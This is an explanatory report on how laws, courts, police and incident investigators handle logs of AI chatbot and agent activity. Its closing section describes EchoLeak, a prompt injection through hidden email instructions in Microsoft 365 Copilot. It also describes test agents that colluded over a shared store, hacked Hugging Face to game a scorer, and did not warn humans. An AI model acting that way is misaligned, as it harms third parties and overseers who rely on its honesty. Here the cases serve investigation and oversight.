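The EU's AI Act will require some logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists one group of these, sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, grading exams, assessing credit and controlling borders. Annex I covers a second group, AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. An ordinary chatbot belongs to neither group, and neither does the correspondence assistant in the bank's case.

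*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The article doesn't say that a log must contain the system's outputs. For a program that scores job applicants, the scores are hard to leave out, because without them nobody could check whether the program treats women worse than men. But the provider might meet the requirement by recording an applicant number, a score and a time, without the text that explained the score.

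Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Other articles set the duty to keep the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for deployers, under Article 26(6).

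The duty to keep a log therefore falls on whoever controls it. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on a model it uses under zero data retention, and an employer runs the tool on its own servers. The firm is the provider of the high-risk system, but the employer controls the log and so has to keep it, while the model's developer can continue to retain no data.

Six months is about six times the 30-day retention period common for business accounts. If half of all cases are discovered within 90 days, a log kept for six months would still exist at discovery in about 75% of cases, compared with 21% for a log kept for 30 days.

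During those six months, the company could refuse a request for deletion because it must legally keep the log. However, Article 19 makes the minimum subject to other laws, in particular data protection law. A company would still need to minimise the personal details in the log and could not treat "at least six months" as permission to keep the log indefinitely.

These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Employers must keep logs for six months, so they could lawfully delete the first logs covered by the rules in June 2028.

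A different part of the Act already requires developers of the most powerful general models to track, document and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for such models promised to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. But this documentation covers only incidents a company has identified, so it doesn't help to find a letter that nobody had noticed.

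### Logs as a way to mark AI content

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to ordinary chatbots. Providers must mark text, images, sound and video from their systems in a form that software can recognise, and must enable people to detect the marks. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Freshfields notes that systems on the market before then had until 2 December to comply.

Recital 133, part of the EU AI Act's introduction, lists logging and fingerprints alongside watermarks and metadata as ways to mark content, and guidelines published in July by the European Commission (2026) repeat the list. But the guidelines also say that providers need not keep a full record of where content came from, and the code of practice on marking doesn't accept a log on its own.

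A provider that hasn't signed the code could try to persuade a regulator that its log was enough, but the guidelines would make this difficult. They call for detection that works across different companies' systems and, ideally, that people can run on their own devices. Anyone with the software can run a watermark detector on their own device, but they would need a copy of the log to search it there.

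Article 50 also gives a provider little justification for keeping account names. The European Commission explains that the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". Providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose, and should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is complete. The bank could therefore use a log kept only under Article 50 to check whether a particular model wrote the letter, but not to find out who asked for it. To keep account names, the provider would need a separate purpose, such as enforcing its terms of use, and a lawful basis for it.

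The code also requires a company that chooses to log outputs to give users "control over what is logged" and over how long the data are kept. According to the European Commission's text, the company must also delete logged outputs immediately after they have served their purpose. The code doesn't explain how much control users get. If they can switch logging off, fraudsters will do so, which would weaken the log further.

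The rules for detection tools also limit what a provider may keep about the people who use them. The provider may hold a submitted text only while the tool checks it and may not keep a verbatim copy afterwards, though it may keep minimal traffic records for security. If the same rules applied to a log search, an auditor might see that an employer had made 60 queries, but not that all 60 were versions of one complaint. A bank that submits a letter to a detection tool can download a digitally signed result with the time and a hash of the letter, which would later help it prove what it submitted and what answer it received.

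The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it adds no obligations beyond the Act. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The largest providers have therefore accepted the conditions on optional logs, but these apply to logs used for marking and not necessarily to a separate log for catching abuse.

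The guidelines do not require marks on source code, very short texts, reasoning, messages between machines, translations, or grammar corrections. The bank's letter would need a watermark because it has roughly 400 tokens, above the code's threshold of 200. But a provider has no duty to mark malware that its model writes, so a log may be the only trace on the provider's side.

### California's detection tool

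California's AI Transparency Act is narrower than Article 50. It covers images, video and sound, but not text, so it wouldn't help with the letter. Its main duties began on 2 August 2026, and an amendment, SB 1000, rewrote them on 30 September, with immediate effect. The amendment removed the exemption for systems with a million monthly users or fewer (CalMatters, 2026).

Under the Act, each provider must offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system. The tool reads a hidden disclosure in the file, which includes the provider's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. A provider could use that identifier to find the right record in its log, but the Act doesn't require it to keep a log. The tool may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed.

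The Act also limits what the provider may keep about people who use the tool. The original version, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), barred a provider from keeping any submitted content longer than necessary. The amended version forbids keeping or using personal information from the tool's users or their files beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply. This seems to allow a provider to keep a submitted picture of a mountain, but not one of an identifiable person. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

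### Incident reports in the United States

California and New York also have laws on serious incidents involving the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as the first such law in the country. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

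Under the text passed by the California Legislature, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, a threshold far above the harm from forty fraudulent letters.

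On its reporting form, the state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't ask for logs. The law does require developers who black out parts of their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years.

A developer could therefore delete the relevant logs before its report is due. Suppose a developer deletes logs after 30 days and discovers on day 20 that its model helped with an attack on day 0. The report is due on day 35, when the log may already be gone. A sensible developer would preserve the log, but SB 53's reporting rules don't require this. The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a developer that keeps little text may discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

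New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed on 27 March brought it close to the California law and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. One important difference is that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the same example, the report would be due on day 23, a week before the log would be deleted, so the regulator could ask for the evidence in time if it acted quickly.

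California and New York exempt these reports from their public-records laws and will instead publish anonymised annual summaries. California's summaries begin on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Under an older federal law, an online service that reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the national clearing house must preserve the contents of its report for a year. Congress extended the period from 90 days in 2024. The duty begins when the company makes the report, so it covers only material that somebody has already found.

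### China's labelling rules

China connects logging with identity more closely than Europe or the United States do. Since 1 September 2025, its labelling measures for AI-generated content have required providers to put a hidden label in a file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Many outputs also need a visible or audible label.

A provider may supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep a log, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. This duty covers some of the requests most likely to interest an investigator. If the bank's fraudster had asked a Chinese provider for an unlabelled letter on 3 March, the provider would have to keep the log until at least 3 September.

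The measures mention information about the recipient but don't expressly require the provider to keep a copy of the text. The provider might therefore know that a user received unlabelled text but be unable to match that text with the letter. A fraudster could also avoid the special log by requesting the ordinary version and deleting its visible label.

Other Chinese rules fill part of this gap. Rules on synthetic media in force since January 2023 require providers to verify users' real identities and keep logs. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep records of network activity and security events for at least six months. A Chinese provider is therefore more likely than a European one to know who holds an account. But China's 2023 measures on generative AI also limit retention, forbidding providers from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that could identify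 the user.

### Who must keep what

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Event logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems, from the same dates | Event logs under their control | At least 6 months |
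| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | No log; they must mark outputs and make the marks detectable | No retention period |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most powerful models | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of image, video and sound generators | No log; they must limit personal data from the checking tool | Only as strictly necessary |
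| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Full versions of redacted safety documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | No output log; they must report incidents within 72 hours | No retention period for outputs |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Online services that report it | Contents of the report | 1 year |
| China's labelling measures | Providers that supply content without a visible label on request | Logs, including who received it | At least 6 months |
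| China's Cybersecurity Law | Companies that run networks | Network logs | At least 6 months |

None of these laws requires a general, searchable archive of what a model writes. A provider could comply with all of them and still have no copy of the bank's letter. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest, because some of those logs will have to include outputs to be useful. But each company will hold its own log, and the Act doesn't require the text to be searchable.

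## How courts and police get access to logs

A provider may have to hand over its logs in court even if no law required it to keep them. The largest test so far is the copyright case The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times and several other news publishers say OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT repeats parts of those articles. They asked for ChatGPT's logs to prove the second claim.

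The bank has only one letter to trace, whereas the publishers want to know which of ChatGPT's answers copied their articles, which number more than 10.8 million according to PPC Land.

### Keeping chats that users had deleted

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. The publishers then argued that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of chats. On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

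*Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a proposed order on sampling from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, also describes the court's concern that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats to avoid liability. This would bias a sample of the remaining chats. If users deleted 10% of chats, and copying were ten times as common in those as in the rest, the sample would show only about half the true rate of copying.

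OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention. For everyone else, the duty lasted about four and a half months. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that on 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already set aside. To comply with privacy law in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the agreement made an exception for requests from those places.

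### The matches or the whole sample

The Times first demanded 1.4 billion chats, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. By July 2025 the publishers were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search those chats itself and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work.

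OpenAI's main argument was privacy. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' own expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, would contain relevant material. The publishers called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

The publishers had good reasons to want the whole sample. OpenAI's search terms could miss a summary that shared few phrases with the original article. The publishers also needed the chats that contained no copying to work out how often copying happens. Wang considered those chats relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

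Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the orders. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein thought Wang had given enough weight to users' privacy, because the sample was limited, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the chats.

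Lawyers often check an opponent's search by reading a random sample of what it left out, but this doesn't work when the relevant material is very rare. If one chat in 830,000 contains a copied passage, a random sample of 10,000 would include such a chat only about 1% of the time, even if the search missed every one. A better check would be to plant 1,000 chats with known copied or reworded passages and count how many the search finds. A neutral expert could run this test without giving the publishers 20 million conversations.

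Removing personal details also interfered with the search. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

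### What OpenAI could already search

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for misleading it about what it could search. Their motion, by News Plaintiffs (2026), quotes a sworn statement from May 2025 by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. Monaco said OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. After questioning Monaco again in April 2026, the publishers allege that OpenAI had already:

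- collected 78 million chats by June 2023 and removed personal details from them;
- built tools, in a programme called Project Giraffe, to test how far ChatGPT repeated existing text;
- searched its API logs, soon after the Times sued, for the examples of copying in the Times's complaint.

If the last allegation is true, OpenAI has already done the kind of search the bank wants.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of consumer chats unsearchable by compressing them, and deleted billions more, along with nearly all its API logs. They say deletions continued after the May 2025 order, and that deletions and processing errors led OpenAI to replace nearly a tenth of the chats chosen for the sample. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat substantial copying as proven, and tell the jury about the deletions.

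In August, OpenAI called the news outlets' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence, according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI considers its conduct routine for a hard-fought case. OpenAI had argued earlier that Project Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers'.

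Monaco's statement would be hard to defend if the publishers describe the later testimony correctly, because 78 million chats is a large set of logs. Outsiders can't check the publishers' description because the key passages are redacted in the public version of the motion. But a tool that works on 78 million prepared chats doesn't show that OpenAI could search tens of billions of compressed ones.

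No ruling on the motion appears to be public as of early December 2026. PPC Land reported in September that the publishers were holding back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on the motion. Hendrix (2026) wrote in November, in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, that Stein had not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use.

The motion also says that OpenAI keeps recent chats in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting them or compressing them for long-term storage. A request made within 30 days of a chat is therefore much easier to answer than a later one, even if the provider still has the text. Monaco estimated that just removing personal details from 20 million chats from the compressed store would take three to four weeks.

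### What the experts found

In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, made up of the set of 78 million and a second set of 10 million. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, gives the results of both sides' searches for word-for-word copying.

| Search | Rate | About one chat in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, 20 million chats | 0.00012% (24 chats) | 830,000 |
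| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |
| All alleged cases from the first expert reports, 108 million chats | 0.00006% (68 chats) | 1.6 million |

The Intercept's rate works out to less than half a chat in the sample of 20 million, so its expert must have searched a larger set. Rates probably differ between publishers partly because their archives differ in size, and the Times claims about 6 million articles.

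These results suggest that ChatGPT rarely repeats long passages of news articles to ordinary users. The longest exact copies OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words. But if 24 in 20 million is typical, 10 billion chats would still contain about 12,000 copies. Because 24 is a small count, chance alone could have put it anywhere between about 15 and 36.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a copy. Aerni and colleagues found much more overlap with existing text, but they counted strings as short as 50 characters from anywhere on the web. The publishers also complain about close summaries, which a search for exact wording would miss, and about answers based on articles that ChatGPT looks up. The 88 million older chats contain no such lookups, so they can't be used to measure how often ChatGPT copies from the articles it finds.

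The case provides little information about tracing a text to a person, because OpenAI removed identifying details from the chats. Criminal investigators usually want those details.

### Warrants for a known person's chats

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out how authorities can get data from companies that store people's messages. Congress wrote it for email and early online storage, and courts have not settled exactly how it applies to chatbots. Under its own policy, OpenAI follows the same general scheme and asks for a search warrant before it discloses prompts or outputs.

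| What the police want | What they normally need |
|---|---|
| Name, contact and payment details, login times | A subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance |
| Other records that don't reveal what a chat contained | A court order based on specific facts |
| Prompts and outputs | A warrant from a judge, based on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |
| A temporary hold on existing records | A letter from the authorities, valid for 90 days and renewable for another 90 |

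The last row would matter most in the bank's case. If the bank went to the police on day 17, a letter sent the same day could stop the record from expiring on day 30, giving the police time to apply for a warrant. The bank can't get a warrant itself. It could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to identify the account holder, but that might take longer than the 13 days left before the record expires.

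Most known cases begin with a suspect. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, citing a picture of a burning city that he had allegedly asked ChatGPT to make months before the fire. Police may not need to get logs from the provider. In Missouri the same autumn, they reported finding a student's apparent confession to vandalising cars in the ChatGPT history on the student's phone.

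When the police already have a suspect, a warrant can be limited to one account and a set period, so nobody else's conversations are searched. The log also supports the evidence from witnesses, location records and the suspect's devices.

### Asking who typed a prompt

Like the bank, police may start with a text and need to find the user behind it. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites. The suspect told an undercover agent in a chat that they used ChatGPT and shared some harmless examples. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another exchange produced a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump.

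In the warrant, investigators asked OpenAI for the account details and other conversations of whoever had entered the prompts. OpenAI provided some data. But the investigators reportedly identified the suspect from details he had revealed to the agent, such as his connection with the US military, so the case doesn't show that a prompt search can identify someone on its own.

The closest precedent is the reverse keyword warrant, which requires a search engine to identify everyone who searched for certain words. After an arson attack killed five members of a family in Denver in 2020, the police had Google look for people who had searched for the house's address in the previous 15 days. The results led to three teenagers. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but the court assumed that the warrant was defective because it gave no reason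 to suspect any particular person. In December 2025 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also allowed evidence from such a search in a rape case.

Opponents argue that such a warrant allows a search of everyone's records to find one suspect. The US Constitution requires warrants to specify what police may search, partly to prevent police from searching every house in a town. Supporters reply that a program does the searching and police see only the matches, so most people lose little privacy.

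The strength of either argument depends on the query. A search for an address may return the accounts of a delivery driver, an estate agent and a worried relative, and a search for the phrase "holding account" could return thousands of bank customers. A search for the exact text of a 310-word letter should return very few accounts, although stock wording or pasted text can still lead to the wrong one. Judges could therefore reasonably limit searches to a narrow period and to long, distinctive text that investigators can connect with the crime, and require a second warrant before the provider reveals any names.

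A prompt is usually harder to search for than an output, because many people type the same short question and the police rarely have the exact wording unless the suspect shares it, as happened in the Homeland Security case. An output such as a fraudulent letter, a threat or a piece of malware reaches its victim as text, which the police can submit directly.

### When a company goes to the police first

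A provider can also report a user without waiting for a request. US law allows it to disclose the contents of messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency poses a risk of death or serious injury. This disclosure is voluntary, but providers have a separate duty to report suspected child sexual abuse material.

In August 2025, OpenAI said its automated systems flag chats that suggest a plan to hurt other people. A small team reviews these chats and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may contact the police. At the time, it did not refer users to the police if they were at risk of harming only themselves, because those conversations are private.

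On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged chats about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent threat, so it did not report them.

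OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It later told the Canadian government that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. It also said that it had loosened its criteria for reporting and would have reported the first account under the new criteria. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

In this case the classifier and the log both worked. Reviewers read the chats eight months before the attack, and OpenAI still had information about the account afterwards. At least in hindsight, OpenAI made the wrong decision about what to do with that information. The ban also left OpenAI with less information, because the attacker could continue on another account with no history of warnings.

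Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police would catch more attackers but also produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 users whose chats reviewers flag for violence would go on to attack somebody. If OpenAI reported every flagged user, then for each report about a future attacker, the police would receive 9,999 about people who would not attack anybody, including novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers showing off. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

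The best argument for reporting more chats is that the police can combine them with what they already know. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it. OpenAI had no access to that history. A chat that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in California may look much more serious to a local officer. This argument works only if the police have the staff to check each report, and if a provider sends thousands, they could miss the few that matter.

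### Families of users who have died

Relatives often want a dead person's chats so they can understand a suicide or decide whether to sue. Some find the chats on the person's device. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, found his conversations on his phone and used them in a lawsuit against OpenAI that August.

Other families have only parts of the chat logs. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit by her estate alleges that the conversations reinforced his delusions. The estate had excerpts because he had posted videos of them online, and it alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full logs. Ars Technica reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had no published policy on what happens to a user's chats after death.

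Most US states have adopted a model law on dead people's digital property. Under it, an executor can get the contents of private messages from a company only if the dead person agreed, for example in a will or an online setting. The executor can more easily get a catalogue of the messages, which lists dates and addresses but not contents. It isn't clear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a private message under this law, because no other person receives it.

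Courts have sometimes sided with families seeking access to a dead relative's account. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that an executor could consent to the release of a dead man's Yahoo emails on his behalf. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl had inherited her Facebook account, including her messages.

Releasing a dead user's chats to family can expose private information, and the user can no longer object. A teenager may have told a chatbot about abuse by the parent who now wants the log, and an adult may have discussed a spouse's or a friend's secrets. But if the provider alone decides what to release, it may withhold the main evidence against itself. A court could let an independent person read the chats first and release those that are relevant to the death.

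Families also need to act quickly. The provider may erase a chat within 30 days if the user deleted it or used ChatGPT's temporary mode. A lawyer's letter giving notice of a possible lawsuit can oblige the provider to keep the relevant records, but grieving relatives may not learn about the chats in time to send one.

### Whether chatbot conversations should be privileged

A legal privilege lets someone keep certain conversations out of court, such as those with a lawyer or, in many cases, a therapist. In July 2025 Altman said that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives and that these conversations should have similar protection. No American court or legislature appears to have created a general privilege for conversations with AI.

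Existing privileges may cover some chats. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that privilege did not cover documents that a fraud defendant had written with Claude and later sent to his lawyers. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms did not promise confidentiality, and the lawyers had not told the defendant to use Claude. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. That judge treated ChatGPT as a tool for preparing her case, and a separate rule protects such preparation.

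The argument for a legal privilege that would keep chatbot conversations out of court is the same as the one for therapists, whose privilege the US Supreme Court recognised in 1996. People speak openly only if they trust that their words will stay private, and society benefits when they get help. Many people who confide in a chatbot can't afford a therapist or a lawyer. Without a privilege, their questions to ChatGPT may become evidence, even though the same questions would stay secret if they could pay a lawyer to answer them.

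Lawyers and therapists, however, need a licence, owe loyalty to the client, and can lose their right to practise if they break their profession's rules. A chatbot provider has none of these obligations and may use conversations for training. People also use the same chatbot for recipes, homework and confessions, so a court would have to work out which messages sought professional help.

A broad privilege could also hide evidence of harm by the provider. If OpenAI could invoke it, the publishers might never have seen the 20 million chats, and the Connecticut estate would have even less chance of getting the logs. Giving the privilege to the user alone would reduce this problem, because users or their heirs could waive it, but the publishers would still need permission from millions of users.

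A narrower rule seems more workable. It could protect a conversation only if the user was seeking legal, medical or psychological help that would be privileged if a professional gave it. Existing privileges exclude a client's request for a lawyer's help with a planned crime, and the same exception would leave the fraudster's request for the bank letter unprotected. Courts could still order de-identified samples of conversations to answer questions about how a model behaves in general.

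## How logs are used to investigate incidents

An incident investigator may start out knowing less than the two sides in a lawsuit, who usually know what they want a log to prove. The investigator may have only the damage to go on, such as a stolen file or an emptied account, and has to work out what happened, in what order, what caused it and how much harm it did. AI agents make this harder because one instruction can set off thousands of steps on several companies' computers.

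### Which records answer which question

Aviation investigators trace a crash from the pilot's last error back to training, supervision and company policy. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, looking for causes in the system's design, its surroundings, and how the agent handled the task. The table adds sequence and extent to their three types of cause.

| What to reconstruct | Example | Records that help most |
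|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The agent read an email, then sent out a file | Actions, tool results, times, identifiers |
| Cause in the design | A filter let hidden instructions through | System prompt, logs of the connecting code, list of changes in each version |
| Cause in the surroundings | An email contained hidden instructions | User's prompt, emails and web pages the agent read, details of its tools |
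| Cause in the agent's handling | The agent treated the email as an order | Reasoning text, answers, actions |
| Extent | The same email reached 200 other inboxes | The same fields for every run, and the victims' own logs |

Ezell and colleagues call an agent's failures in handling a task "cognitive errors", without assuming that agents think as people do. These errors can occur when the agent is noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. An agent adding card payments to a website, for example, may overlook payment code that already exists, misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only once, choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or write otherwise correct code that doesn't handle errors.

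One incident can have all three types of cause. In 2025, security researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a cause in Copilot's surroundings, and the filters that missed it were a cause in its design. The third cause was how Copilot handled the hidden text, but the public reports don't establish whether it misidentified the text as a request from its user, or identified it as suspicious and followed it anyway. Separating emails more clearly from commands might fix the first problem but not the second. Investigators would need the email, the system's internal prompts and the reasoning text to find out which occurred.

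Ezell and colleagues propose including only part of this material in an incident report: the exact model version, the tools, and extracts from the log without personal details. The developer or deployer would keep the complete log for investigators, and keep it longer if the agent could spend money or use someone's accounts.

They also want developers to record what changed in each version. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Conversation logs would show the flattery but not those changes.

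The framework has had little testing. Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak using only public information, so their paper doesn't show how well the framework works with a full set of records. They also warn that regulators with access to sensitive logs may lack the expertise to analyse them.

### What the records of the Hugging Face attack established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of one agent's run, and more than 70,000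 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents shared a store of software packages, and some found they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

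| Time (UTC) | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents get administrator rights over the package store | A transcript that OpenAI supplied on request |
| 4–6 July | The store fails, and OpenAI investigates and replaces it | OpenAI's statements |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | Its transcript and messages |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet | Its transcript and messages |
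| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets access to files on a Hugging Face server | Its transcript and messages |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Its transcript and messages |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | End times of the transcripts |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | Transcripts with failed logins |

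The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual steps, so the researchers had to estimate when each step happened. They also traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. A single transcript might show only that an agent read a message and changed its plans. By tracing the messages, the researchers could tell who had assigned the work and where the idea had come from.

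The agents' reasoning text changed the explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the exercises. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding data that would help them fool the scorer, but OpenAI had no such check.

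The researchers also found that impossible tasks were one reason agents looked for ways to cheat. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited in the way the exercise requires, and the agents that tried to find ways to cheat had usually been assigned one of these.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. The researchers also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though three to six had briefly considered it.

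Hugging Face used its own records of the attack to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. A victim's log can show what an intruder touched, but usually not why. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning, but The Decoder reports that at least a week passed before the company realised its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

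A log can help much sooner if somebody is watching it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites another OpenAI case, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The agent still kept running for another two and a half hours.

### What was missing or unreliable

Some evidence disappeared before the attack, when OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July and erased the messages that agents had left in the old one. Engineers can easily destroy evidence this way while fixing a problem, so it is safer to copy a system before replacing it.

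The first transcripts the researchers received were also a poor sample. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, and these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the researchers pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

The researchers had mistaken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned from the larger set that it was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

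To estimate how much was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the step that produced each one. It found the step for 93. For six more, it identified the likely sender but not the step, sometimes because the transcript broke off early or the sender's computer had restarted and lost part of the record. The remaining message had no known sender.

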